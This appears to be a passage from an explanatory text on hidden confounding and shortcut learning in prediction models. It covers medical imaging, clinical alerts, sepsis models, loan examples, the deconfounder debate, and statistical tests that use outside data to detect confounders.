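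Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. When the network trained on both collections was tested on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it was 0.815.

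Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so that result is imprecise. The researchers therefore also varied the training data, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but changing how the cases were split between the two hospitals. A network trained on data in which pneumonia was far more common at one hospital did better on new images from those two hospitals than a network trained on equal rates, but it did no better on the Indiana X-rays.

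Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data collected this way and found that their predictive performance halved on outside data. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray. When the researchers swapped the markers between images of an infected and an uninfected patient, the predictions shifted with the markers.

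Testing a model at a new hospital does not always expose a shortcut. The COVID-19 networks also used how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in the outside data too. Some of their performance on that data may therefore have come from positioning rather than from signs of disease in the lungs.

The problem persists in foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen found that ten such models for microscope images of tissue all strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of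 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Correcting for staining and other differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about the hospital an image came from without relying on it. In one study it reviews, removing most of the hospital signal from a tissue model reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But removing the signal does not always improve the model, because the hospital or scanner may also reflect real differences in how ill patients are.

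### When alerts remove the outcomes

Hospitals monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what later happens to patients. If staff act on the predictions, some of those outcomes will be missing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studies this problem in models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. When a model predicts a result with high confidence, an alert advises the doctor not to order the test.

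In a simulation based on Stanford hospital records, alerts led doctors to stop ordering the tests whose results were easiest to predict. The hospital could then measure accuracy only on the harder cases that remained. The observed AUC fell by up to 20%, although the models were as accurate as before. A hospital that mistook this drop for a real decline in accuracy might switch off a useful model.

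In practice, doctors would ignore some alerts and order the test anyway, giving the hospital a few results for these cases. But a doctor may ignore an alert because of something not in the record, which makes these results as unrepresentative as the loans the officers approved. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the hospital instead withhold a small share of alerts at random. If it withholds 5%, it counts each of those cases as 20 when calculating accuracy. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUC without assumptions about why doctors ignore alerts. The estimates become noisier as the hospital withholds a smaller share of alerts.

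The type of selection also affects which measures become inaccurate. In a simpler simulation, Corbin and colleagues used a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.84. When hard cases were more likely to have labels, the AUC fell to 0.68 but the model still looked well calibrated. When the outcome itself affected which cases had labels, the AUC stayed at 0.84 but the model looked badly calibrated.

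Hidden confounding often resembles the second situation. The officers' questions about work made applicants who would default less likely to receive loans, so a model that correctly predicted a 19% default rate for all applicants would seem to overestimate risk when tested on the 700 approved loans. A bank that checked only AUC might miss this discrepancy.

### Harmful models that stay accurate

Monitoring can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to treat fewer end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted chances.

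Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and until now has treated everyone. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous but respond better to radiotherapy.

| | Predicted to survive six months | Survive if everyone is treated | Survive if the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

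The model's predictions match the hospital's records. But when the hospital acts on the predictions, it withdraws radiotherapy from patients who benefit from it and continues to treat patients who do not. Twenty more people die within six months. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it rated as likely to die now die more often. The hospital could not have foreseen this harm from its old records, because every patient in them had received radiotherapy and the records contained no outcomes without it.

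The reverse can happen when doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients. If the treatment works, fewer of them have the predicted outcome, and the AUC falls. So a change in AUC means little unless one knows whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
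| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results come from a simple setting with two types of patient, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. In this setting, deploying a model can harm patients while its AUC rises, even without extreme treatment effects. The paper leaves more complicated policies to future work.

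Checking calibration would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But good calibration is not a sign of success either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each type of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. A model that is well calibrated before deployment and then improves treatment must therefore become miscalibrated.

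They conclude that hospitals should monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy, and criticise US and European regulators for concentrating on accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can still mislead if other things changed at the same time, so they recommend randomised trials. They also suggest that successful treatment could partly explain poor results like those from the outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, but they give no evidence that it did.

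### Sepsis warnings

A doctor's suspicion of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is at first a hidden variable, but it enters the record when the doctor orders a blood culture or antibiotics. A sepsis model with access to these orders can score well by detecting that staff are already worried, but a warning at that point is of little use to them. Evaluators can check for this by counting only the predictions made before staff acted.

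When evaluators count only the predictions a model made before doctors took some action, the result depends on which action they choose. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports little or no fall in AUC when the evaluators counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. But under one common definition of sepsis, AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

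Another check is to compare a model's performance on patients whom staff already suspected of having the condition with its performance on the rest. In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, a model identified 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff had ordered sepsis screening within 30 minutes of triage, the first assessment on arrival, and 76% of the other sepsis cases. Part of the gap is probably because obvious cases are easier for both doctors and models to identify, but a warning is most useful in cases that staff have not yet noticed.

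A model's measured accuracy also depends on how evaluators count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version of the Epic model in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Staff have to respond to a score when it appears, without knowing whether it will be the patient's highest.

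Live alerts make evaluation harder still. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, hospitals used the new Epic model to alert staff while the original ran silently. As with the child welfare calls, a correct warning counts as an error if staff act on it and prevent the outcome. If a warning leads to more tests, staff may diagnose cases they would have missed, which makes the model look better. Only the new model's alerts could influence staff in these ways, so comparing the two versions' accuracy may favour one of them. Randomly withholding alerts would help, as it did with the blood tests, but withholding a sepsis warning could harm a patient far more than an unnecessary blood test would.

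## Why the recorded data cannot show that a confounder is missing

No analysis of a bank's files can show whether its loan officers acted on something they didn't write down, because the files would be the same even if the risks among refused applicants were very different.

### Two banks with the same records

In the loan example, the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 40%. A second, hypothetical bank receives 1,000 identical applications, but every applicant there has a 10% risk of default. Its officers refuse 300 of them for reasons unrelated to repayment, such as being tired at the end of the day.

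| | Loan example | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 700 |
| Defaults among approved | 70 | 70 |
| Refused | 300 | 300 |
| Defaults if the bank had lent to the refused | 120 | 30 |
| True risk for this application | 19% | 10% |

Both banks have only the first three rows on file. A developer would train the same model from either set of files, and it would predict 10%. If lending is profitable only below a 15% risk and each bank relies on the form alone, the second bank should approve this application and the first should refuse it.

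### The general proof

A full description of the applicants has three parts: how common each type of application is, how often officers approved it, and how risky the approved and refused applicants were. Multiplied together, they give the joint distribution:

P(X, D, Y(1)) = P(X) × P(D | X) × P(Y(1) | X, D)

The records determine the first two parts, but they determine the third only for approved applicants. Let q(x) be the risk of default among refused applicants with covariates x. For each x, q(x) can be any number from 0 to 1, and the product of the three parts is still a valid probability distribution. The records omit the outcomes of refused applicants, so we get from this distribution to the records by adding those applicants' probabilities of default and repayment. These are q(x) and 1 − q(x), which always sum to 1, so every choice of q(x) produces the same records.

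Unconfoundedness assumes that q(x), the risk refused applicants would have had with a loan, equals the risk among approved applicants with the same x. Every possible value of q(x) fits the records equally well, so the records can neither refute nor confirm this assumption. Rambachan and colleagues write δ(x) for the refused risk minus the approved risk. In the loan example, δ could be anything from −0.1 to 0.9, so the records give only a range for the true risk.

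No statistical test can show which bank has the confounder. A test is a calculation on the records, so it has the same chance of a positive result at both banks. If it gives a false positive at the second bank 5% of the time, it will detect the real confounder at the first bank only 5% of the time.

The problem remains even when every case has a recorded outcome. If a child welfare agency finds different outcomes among investigated and uninvestigated families, the investigations may have caused the difference, or screeners may have heard something on the phone that set the families apart. Liu and Xie (2025) likewise point out in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* that different causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) can produce the same distribution of data. Their own test for hidden confounding needs outside information, because it compares the records with a randomised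 trial.

### Why the usual checks pass

Suppose a developer tests the 10% forecast on approved loans held out from training. The mean squared error is 0.09 at both banks. Across all applicants, it would still be 0.09 at the second bank, but 0.162 in the loan example. In the loan example, the correct forecast of 19% has an error of 0.098 on approved loans, so the test wrongly ranks it below the 10% forecast. Cross-validation repeats this comparison on different splits of the same loans and, with enough loans, will also select the 10% forecast.

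A calibration check cannot detect the missing confounder either, because among approved loans with a 10% forecast, 10% default at both banks. Rambachan and colleagues show that calibration, mean squared error, and true and false positive rates across all applicants depend on the unknown δ(x). The records therefore cannot identify either the risk or the model's accuracy across all applicants.

More loans of the same kind would only make the bank more confident in the 10% figure. A more flexible model could not distinguish between these applicants, because it can only find patterns in the covariates that a simpler model would miss, and these applicants all have the same covariates. Even a perfect model of the approved loans would predict 10% for every one of them.

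### How extra covariates can do harm

A developer who doesn't know what is missing can't be sure that recording more about each applicant will reduce the error, and some covariates increase it.

Suppose the bank has two branches, each with 500 applicants and the same share of people who have lost a job. The lenient branch approves everyone, and 95 of its borrowers (19%) default. The strict branch asks about work and approves 200 people, none of whom has lost a job. Ten of them (5%) default. A model that ignores the branch would predict 15% for everyone, since 105 of the 700 borrowers defaulted. This is 4 points too low for unscreened applicants, who default at a rate of 19%.

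With the branch as an input, the model would predict 19% at the lenient branch and 5% at the strict one. Its average forecast would be 12%, 7 points too low, and its forecast for the strict branch would be 14 points too low. Statisticians call this bias amplification, and it can happen when a covariate affects the decision but not the outcome. Here, the lenient branch's loans partly made up for the loans missing at the strict branch only while the model pooled the two branches.

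The larger model would still do better on held-out loans, because the branch predicts default among approved applicants. The bank could detect the problem from the gap between branches only if it knew that both attracted similar applicants, because the same files could come from a strict branch in a neighbourhood with safer borrowers.

As VanderWeele and Shpitser showed, adjusting for a covariate can also create bias where there was none. Suppose officers approve everyone the branch manager knows and a random quarter of the other applicants. The manager knows a fifth of applicants, and being known to the manager has no bearing on repayment. A fifth of the applicants the manager knows, and a fifth of the rest, have irregular incomes, which officers never ask about. Applicants with irregular incomes have a 50% risk of default, compared with 10% for everyone else. Approved applicants default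 at 18%, which is also the true rate for all applicants.

Now suppose the bank adds a covariate recording whether the manager has put a note on the account. Managers write notes about people they know and people with irregular incomes, so any applicant with a note whom the manager doesn't know must have an irregular income. The officers refused three-quarters of these applicants. About 23% of approved applicants with a note default, but the true risk for all applicants with a note is about 32%. Knowing the manager and having an irregular income are linked among applicants with a note, although they are unrelated among applicants in general.

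Extra inputs can also do harm when the label is a poor proxy, even if nothing confounded past decisions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers models that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. When two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of offenders. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may be more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

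Their theorem gives the change in mean squared error when a developer adds an input. Among people with the same values of the other inputs, let V be the average variance of the new model's forecasts, and C the average covariance between those forecasts and the true outcome. Then:

change in error = V − 2C

The new input helps only if C is more than half of V. When a developer measures error against the proxy instead, C always equals V, so the error changes by −V and the new input never appears to do harm.

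Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county to compare models with and without neighbourhood as a predictor. They had no data on actual offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions about its link to neighbourhood. The model without neighbourhood did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and the model with neighbourhood did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Choosing between the models therefore requires an assumption that can't be checked with arrest data.

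Researchers also had a more direct measure of the true outcome for one healthcare tool, which predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. A model with 128 inputs describing only current health found more patients with high needs than a model with 150 inputs that included past costs and demographics, regardless of how many places the care programme had. The smaller model also selected more Black patients.

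### The deconfounder

The most prominent challenge to this view came from Wang and Blei, who argued in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018; journal version 2019) that a hidden confounder can leave traces in the data if it affects many causes at once.

"The Blessings of Multiple Causes" gives the example of a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre affects both casting and revenue, so it is an unobserved confounder if the data don't include it. But certain actors tend to appear together in action films, so the casts contain clues about genre. The paper's method, called the deconfounder, uses these clues in three steps.

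1. Fit a factor model to the casts. This model gives each film a hidden variable z such that, among films with the same z, one actor's presence is unrelated to another's: P(a₁, …, aₘ | z) = P(a₁ | z) × … × P(aₘ | z).
2. Estimate z for each film from its cast.
3. Use that estimate as a substitute for the hidden confounder when calculating each actor's effect on revenue.

Researchers can check the factor model by testing how well it predicts casting data they held back. Wang and Blei also assume that no hidden variable affects both revenue and the casting of just one actor. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but argue that it is weaker than assuming no hidden confounders at all.

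The deconfounder needs several causes for each case, such as the different drugs a patient takes. It would not help the bank, which makes one decision about each applicant.

#### The counterexamples

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two counterexamples to the general claim behind multi-cause methods. In the first, a hidden variable affects all the causes and the outcome, and every relationship is linear. Data on the causes can be used to estimate how strongly the hidden variable affects them, but not how strongly it affects the outcome. In a numerical example, the same data are consistent with effects almost twice as large as the true ones and with effects in the opposite direction. If each cause's link to the hidden variable weakens as the number of causes grows, this range stays just as wide relative to the true effects.

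In the second counterexample, the hidden variable has two values, and we can work out exactly how common each value is from the causes. Suppose 30% of all patients have a hidden illness. Among patients who take a certain combination of drugs, half have the illness and 30% die. The data don't show how many of the patients who died were ill. If all of them were, the death rate on the drugs is 60% for ill patients and zero for the others, so if everyone took the combination, the death rate would be 0.3 × 60% = 18%. If none of them were, it would be 0.7 × 60% = 42%. The records fit both possibilities, as they did with the two banks.

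With enough causes, researchers may be able to work out the hidden variable for each case, but then some combinations of causes and hidden variable never appear in the data. If a cast always reveals the genre, no comedy in the data has the cast of an action film, so there is no evidence of how much such a comedy would earn. D'Amour proves that the effects are not identified unless there is no confounding or researchers restrict the form of the relationship between the outcome, the causes and the hidden variable.

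In a simulation with 15,000 data points, D'Amour fitted a flexible model with a weak penalty, a technical setting that would normally matter little with so much data. The data allowed a range of estimates, and the penalty determined where in that range the estimate fell. After D'Amour added two proxies, which are extra variables that the confounder affects, the penalty made almost no difference.

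Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, rejected the method's premise because unconfoundedness is compatible with any observed data, so a good fit to the causes can't establish it. They also warned that the substitute might include consequences of the causes. If one drug has side effects that doctors treat with a second drug, a variable that makes the two prescriptions look unrelated may contain information about those side effects. Adjusting for it would then hide part of the first drug's effect.

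The later note *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) gives a simple example with two causes that behave like independent coin flips. A case's potential outcome is 1 if the causes differ and 0 if they match. Either cause alone is unrelated to the potential outcome, but together they determine it. Because the causes are independent, a factor model can fit them perfectly with a hidden variable that is pure noise, and adjusting for that variable leaves the confounding in place.

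#### The reply

In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.*, Wang and Blei (2019) denied that their work had foundational errors. Their theorems require the causes to determine the substitute confounder exactly, a condition Wang and Blei expect to hold when there are very many causes and only a few hidden factors. They argued that when it holds, the substitute can't pick up variables connected to only one cause. They also acknowledged that the method makes estimates noisier, and they don't recommend it when the causes affect one another.

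In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) restated their assumptions and pointed out that the coin example violates them, because the coins don't determine the noise variable. They wrote that the deconfounder is "not a turnkey solution" and still depends on assumptions that researchers can't check. In their view, the method uses information about confounders that the causes have already revealed, so it doesn't contradict the general limit.

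Ogburn and colleagues updated their note in April 2020 and agreed that the new assumptions were enough to control for confounding. But they argued that the original theorems then fail, because they use the average outcome for combinations of causes and confounder that can't occur if the causes determine the confounder. They compared this to asking for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei had acknowledged the problem of missing combinations, but said that further technical assumptions in the theorems dealt with it.

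#### Does it work in practice?

*Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2020) examines whether the deconfounder improves on an ordinary regression of the outcome on all the causes. The deconfounder calculates its substitute confounder from the causes, so the substitute adds no information that the regression lacks. The paper proves that under the deconfounder's assumptions, the bias of the ordinary regression also disappears as the number of causes grows. This requires each confounder to affect an ever-growing number of causes strongly enough.

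They also repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, and neither method was reliably better. On the film data, both gave implausible results. By their estimates, the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who is on screen for about 200 seconds in Marvel films, increased the films' revenue more than eightfold, adding $15.5 billion. Adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable estimates. Budget affects both revenue and the casting of many actors, so it is the kind of confounder the deconfounder should have found.

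Researchers still extend and use the method. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) applies it to places that affect their neighbours, treating exposures in nearby places as the multiple causes. *Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (2026) uses it to estimate the effects of marketing labels in AI-written advertisements. But in *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference*, Faruque, Ravi and Wang (2026) use proxies instead, and note that researchers have repeatedly questioned the method's guarantees.

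Some recent work replaces the disputed assumptions with narrower ones. Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, prove that effects can be identified when the hidden confounder takes a limited number of values and at least three treatments are independent given its value. D'Amour's second counterexample also meets these conditions, so they can't be sufficient alone. The result must also depend on assumptions about how the treatments and the confounder affect the outcome, which can't be fully tested with the recorded data.

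## Detecting a hidden confounder with outside information

A bank cannot learn from its own files what its loan officers left out of them, so a bank that suspects a hidden confounder has to bring in other evidence or make further assumptions. Several tests use such evidence or assumptions, but each can produce false alarms, and none can show that a confounder is absent.

### Testing whether experts know more than the records

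If an expert's forecasts are right more often than the recorded facts can explain, the expert must know something the records lack. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test called ExpertTest, which requires the covariates, the expert's forecast and the outcome for every case.

1. Pair cases that have identical or nearly identical covariates.
2. In each pair, swap the two forecasts with a probability of one half. Repeat this for the whole dataset many times.
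3. Compare how well the real forecasts and the swapped forecasts fit the outcomes.

If the experts used nothing beyond the covariates, the swapped forecasts would fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The p-value is roughly the share of swapped datasets that fit at least as well as the real dataset.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a forecast of an adverse outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The covariates were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk.

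The doctors' decisions had lower overall accuracy than a rule based on the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time. That rule would have admitted 98% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, compared with 99% for the doctors.

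The test still found that the doctors had extra information. It used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one had an adverse outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome in 42 of the 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance (p < 0.001).

The doctors therefore seem to have known something relevant that is not among the nine inputs, though it may be in the hospital's records. For example, the score does not include blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding, but some patients' charts list them. So the result does not prove that the doctors knew something missing from the charts, and a developer could add facts that are in the charts to a model.

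A negative result is weak evidence that experts know nothing extra, because few pairs are informative. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, only six were informative and the result was not significant (p = 0.061). Using more pairs means accepting worse matches, which can make an expert who relies only on the covariates seem to have extra knowledge. Alur and colleagues say their method does not scale well to large numbers of covariates. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) instead uses larger groups of cases that no model in a given class can distinguish, and checks whether experts' forecasts vary with the outcomes within each group.

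A more serious problem is that the decision can change the outcome, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not allow for this. Suppose two patients have the same minor bleed, and a doctor admits one of them at random. A specialist treats the admitted patient urgently, while the other recovers at home. Only the admitted patient is counted as having an "adverse outcome", so the test would indicate knowledge the doctor did not have. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited in their study, because emergency doctors did not usually choose the later treatment and the data included patients who were sent home and came back.

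ExpertTest can also miss real knowledge when the decision affects the outcome. In the earlier child welfare example, investigations lowered the risk of the families who sounded most distressed to that of the other families, so the test would not detect that knowledge. It also cannot be used on the bank's approval decisions, because the refused applicants have no outcomes.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to decisions meant to change outcomes. It studied five advisers at Georgia State University who supported students using an algorithm that flagged those at risk. The advisers had logged 5,269 meetings and the steps they took in each, such as suggesting a change of schedule. Five types of step were related to students' later grades or persistence after accounting for the data available to an algorithm.

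One would expect this if advisers chose those steps using what students had told them, but also if the steps worked for whoever received them. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot show that an action was expertly targeted, so they also read the advisers' comments. These mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances that the algorithm's data did not include.

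### Comparing the records with a randomised trial

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison directly. Suppose the bank in the loan example lends to 200 new applicants with the same form, chosen at random instead of by its officers. It should see about 38 defaults, or 19%, compared with 10% in its files. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

The test by Liu and Xie applies this comparison to the effects of a treatment. It estimates the average effect separately from a trial and from observational records, adjusting for the covariates. It then resamples both datasets many times and recalculates the gap between the two estimates each time. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the test rejects unconfoundedness.

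Liu and Xie tried the test on a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They drew 200 of the 4,165 pupils at random to serve as the trial. They built a confounded dataset from the rest by dropping some pupils according to their scores and their school's location. When the analysis left out location, small classes appeared to raise scores by 24.7 points in the trial and 41.4 points in the confounded data, and the test detected the difference. When the analysis included location, the estimates were 25.4 and 29.6 points, and the difference was not significant.

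The second result also shows that failing to detect bias is weak evidence that there is none. Liu and Xie had removed the lower-scoring half of pupils in small classes at urban and suburban schools, and the higher-scoring half of pupils in regular classes at the other schools. Adjusting for location should not fully correct for this, but a trial of 200 pupils was too small to reveal any remaining bias. More observational records help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the noise in the trial's estimate.

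A positive result can have other causes. The two groups may differ in ways that change how well the treatment works. Liu and Xie also warn that analysts often adjust for variables that the treatment affected, which would make the estimates differ even if nobody had used hidden information.

#### A lower bound on the strength of confounding

With enough data, a test of this kind will reject almost any observational study, because most have at least a little hidden confounding. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) therefore ask how strong the confounding must be. They measure its strength by Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden variable raises or lowers the odds of treatment among people with the same covariates. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding.

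For any assumed confounding strength Γ, the observational data give a range of possible average effects. If the trial's estimate falls outside that range by more than chance would explain, the true strength must be greater than Γ. The method raises Γ from 1 until the range is consistent with the trial, and that value is a lower bound on the true strength.

The same reasoning applies to the default rate in the loan example. The odds of approval are 7 to 3 for all applicants but only 1 to 3 for those who have lost a job, so the true strength is 7. If a trial established that the overall default risk was 19%, however, the lower bound would be only 4. A hidden variable that identified exactly who would default could produce the same records with a strength of 4, since the officers approved 70 of the 190 applicants who would default, which is odds of 7 to 12. Job loss predicts default less precisely,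 so it needs a stronger link with approval to produce the same records. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also find in simulations that the bound gets closer to the true strength as the hidden variable becomes more closely related to the outcome.

The method was also applied to the Women's Health Initiative, which included a trial and an observational study of hormone replacement therapy. The observational study had suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, while the trial suggested the opposite. Researchers later traced much of the conflict to how long women had already been taking hormones. The table compares each lower bound with the breakdown value, the smallest confounding strength at which the observational data would be consistent with no effect.

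| Outcome | Women in the observational data | Lower bound on Γ | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Including past users | 1.224 | 1.164 |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.009 | 1.017 |
| Stroke | Including past users | 1.207 | 1.172 |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.052 | 1.017 |

In three of the four rows, the confounding was at least strong enough to overturn the observational result. For heart disease among women with no previous use, confounding was detectable, but the lower bound on its strength was below the breakdown value. It could still be strong enough to overturn the observational result, because its true strength could be well above the lower bound.

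The method assumes that the trial was properly randomised, that its participants resemble some of the people in the observational study, and that the treatment has the same average effect in both studies for people with the same covariates. If the last assumption fails, the resulting difference between the studies will look like confounding. The test also cannot detect biases that cancel out on average, and it provides no information about types of people who were not in the trial.

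### Comparing sites

When no trial exists, differences between sites can provide some evidence. In the earlier example of two bank branches, the strict branch's lower default rate might only have reflected safer applicants. But if the bank had 50 branches and the stricter ones consistently had fewer defaults among borrowers with the same application, the pattern would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the strict branches were screening on something unrecorded, or branches in safer areas tended to be strict.

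*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) presents a formal test based on similar reasoning. At each site, the test fits one model of who receives treatment and another of how outcomes depend on treatment and the covariates. It then measures how much the coefficients of the two models vary together across sites. It estimates how much they would vary together by chance by randomly reassigning the treatment coefficients among the sites and repeating the calculation.

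The test assumes that the reasons sites differ in treatment decisions are unrelated to the reasons they differ in outcomes. A hidden confounder affects both the treatment model and the outcome model, so the differences between sites in the two models become related. Karlsson and Krijthe prove this for a linear model, provided that either treatment practices or the distribution of the hidden variable differs between sites.

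A rejection means there is hidden confounding or one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, hospitals that treat patients more aggressively might also have better nurses, which would link the two models without any confounding. A lender could compare years instead of branches, but a recession may tighten lending standards and raise default rates at the same time.

An older approach checks whether people with the same covariates and treatment have the same outcomes at every site. In simulations, it worked best when there were few sites, but it gave false alarms when outcomes differed between sites for other reasons. The new test avoided this problem but gave too many false alarms when its models had the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship.

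Karlsson and Krijthe also used records of US twin births, treating each state as a site and simulating the treatments and outcomes so they knew the right answer. Their test detected missing confounders more often than the alternatives did, and kept false alarms below 5% when all five confounders were in the data. They had given the test's models the correct form, which an analyst working with real data could not be sure of doing.

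### Tests that use a single dataset

*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one dataset from one site. The test regresses the outcome on the treatment and covariates twice, giving more weight the second time to cases with large values of these inputs. If the model is right and there is no hidden confounder, both regressions should find the same relationship. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the test flags a hidden confounder.

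This test is consistent with the proof that records alone cannot reveal a confounder, because it relies on assumptions that the proof does not make. The hidden variable's effect must add to the other effects rather than interact with them, the noise must be independent of the treatment and covariates, and the data must not follow a normal distribution. The regression must also be able to represent the true relationship.

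A fully flexible regression would estimate the average outcome for each combination of treatment and covariates. Weighting some combinations more heavily does not change those averages, so the weighted and unweighted regressions would agree even if a confounder had distorted every average. They can disagree only when the chosen family of curves cannot fit the averages in the data. A hidden confounder could cause that, but so could choosing the wrong curves.

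Chen and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in an earlier version of the test, which allowed only straight-line relationships and often mistook curved ones for confounding. Their own version gave no false alarms in the main experiment and detected more than 95% of the stronger confounders. But they had simulated the treatments and outcomes from records of twins, using squared terms and noise that met the test's assumptions. A bank cannot be sure its data meet those assumptions, and a yes-or-no outcome such as default violates the one about noise, because outcomes vary more when the risk is near 50% than when it is near zero.

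### Negative controls

Another check uses a negative control outcome, which is something the decision could not have affected but the suspected hidden variable could. If the decision still appears to affect this outcome after adjustment for the covariates, the analysis is flawed.

Flu vaccine research provides an example. *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations* cites studies of US health plan data in which vaccination appeared to reduce older people's deaths from all causes by 47%, but their hospital stays for pneumonia or flu by only 27%. Flu accounts for less than 10% of deaths in this age group, so the vaccine could not have cut deaths by 47%.

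Researchers suspected that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated against flu, so they looked at outcomes outside the flu season, when the vaccine should have little to prevent. A systematic review, *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, found that nearly half of the studies it examined showed significant protection outside the season, even after adjusting for recorded differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

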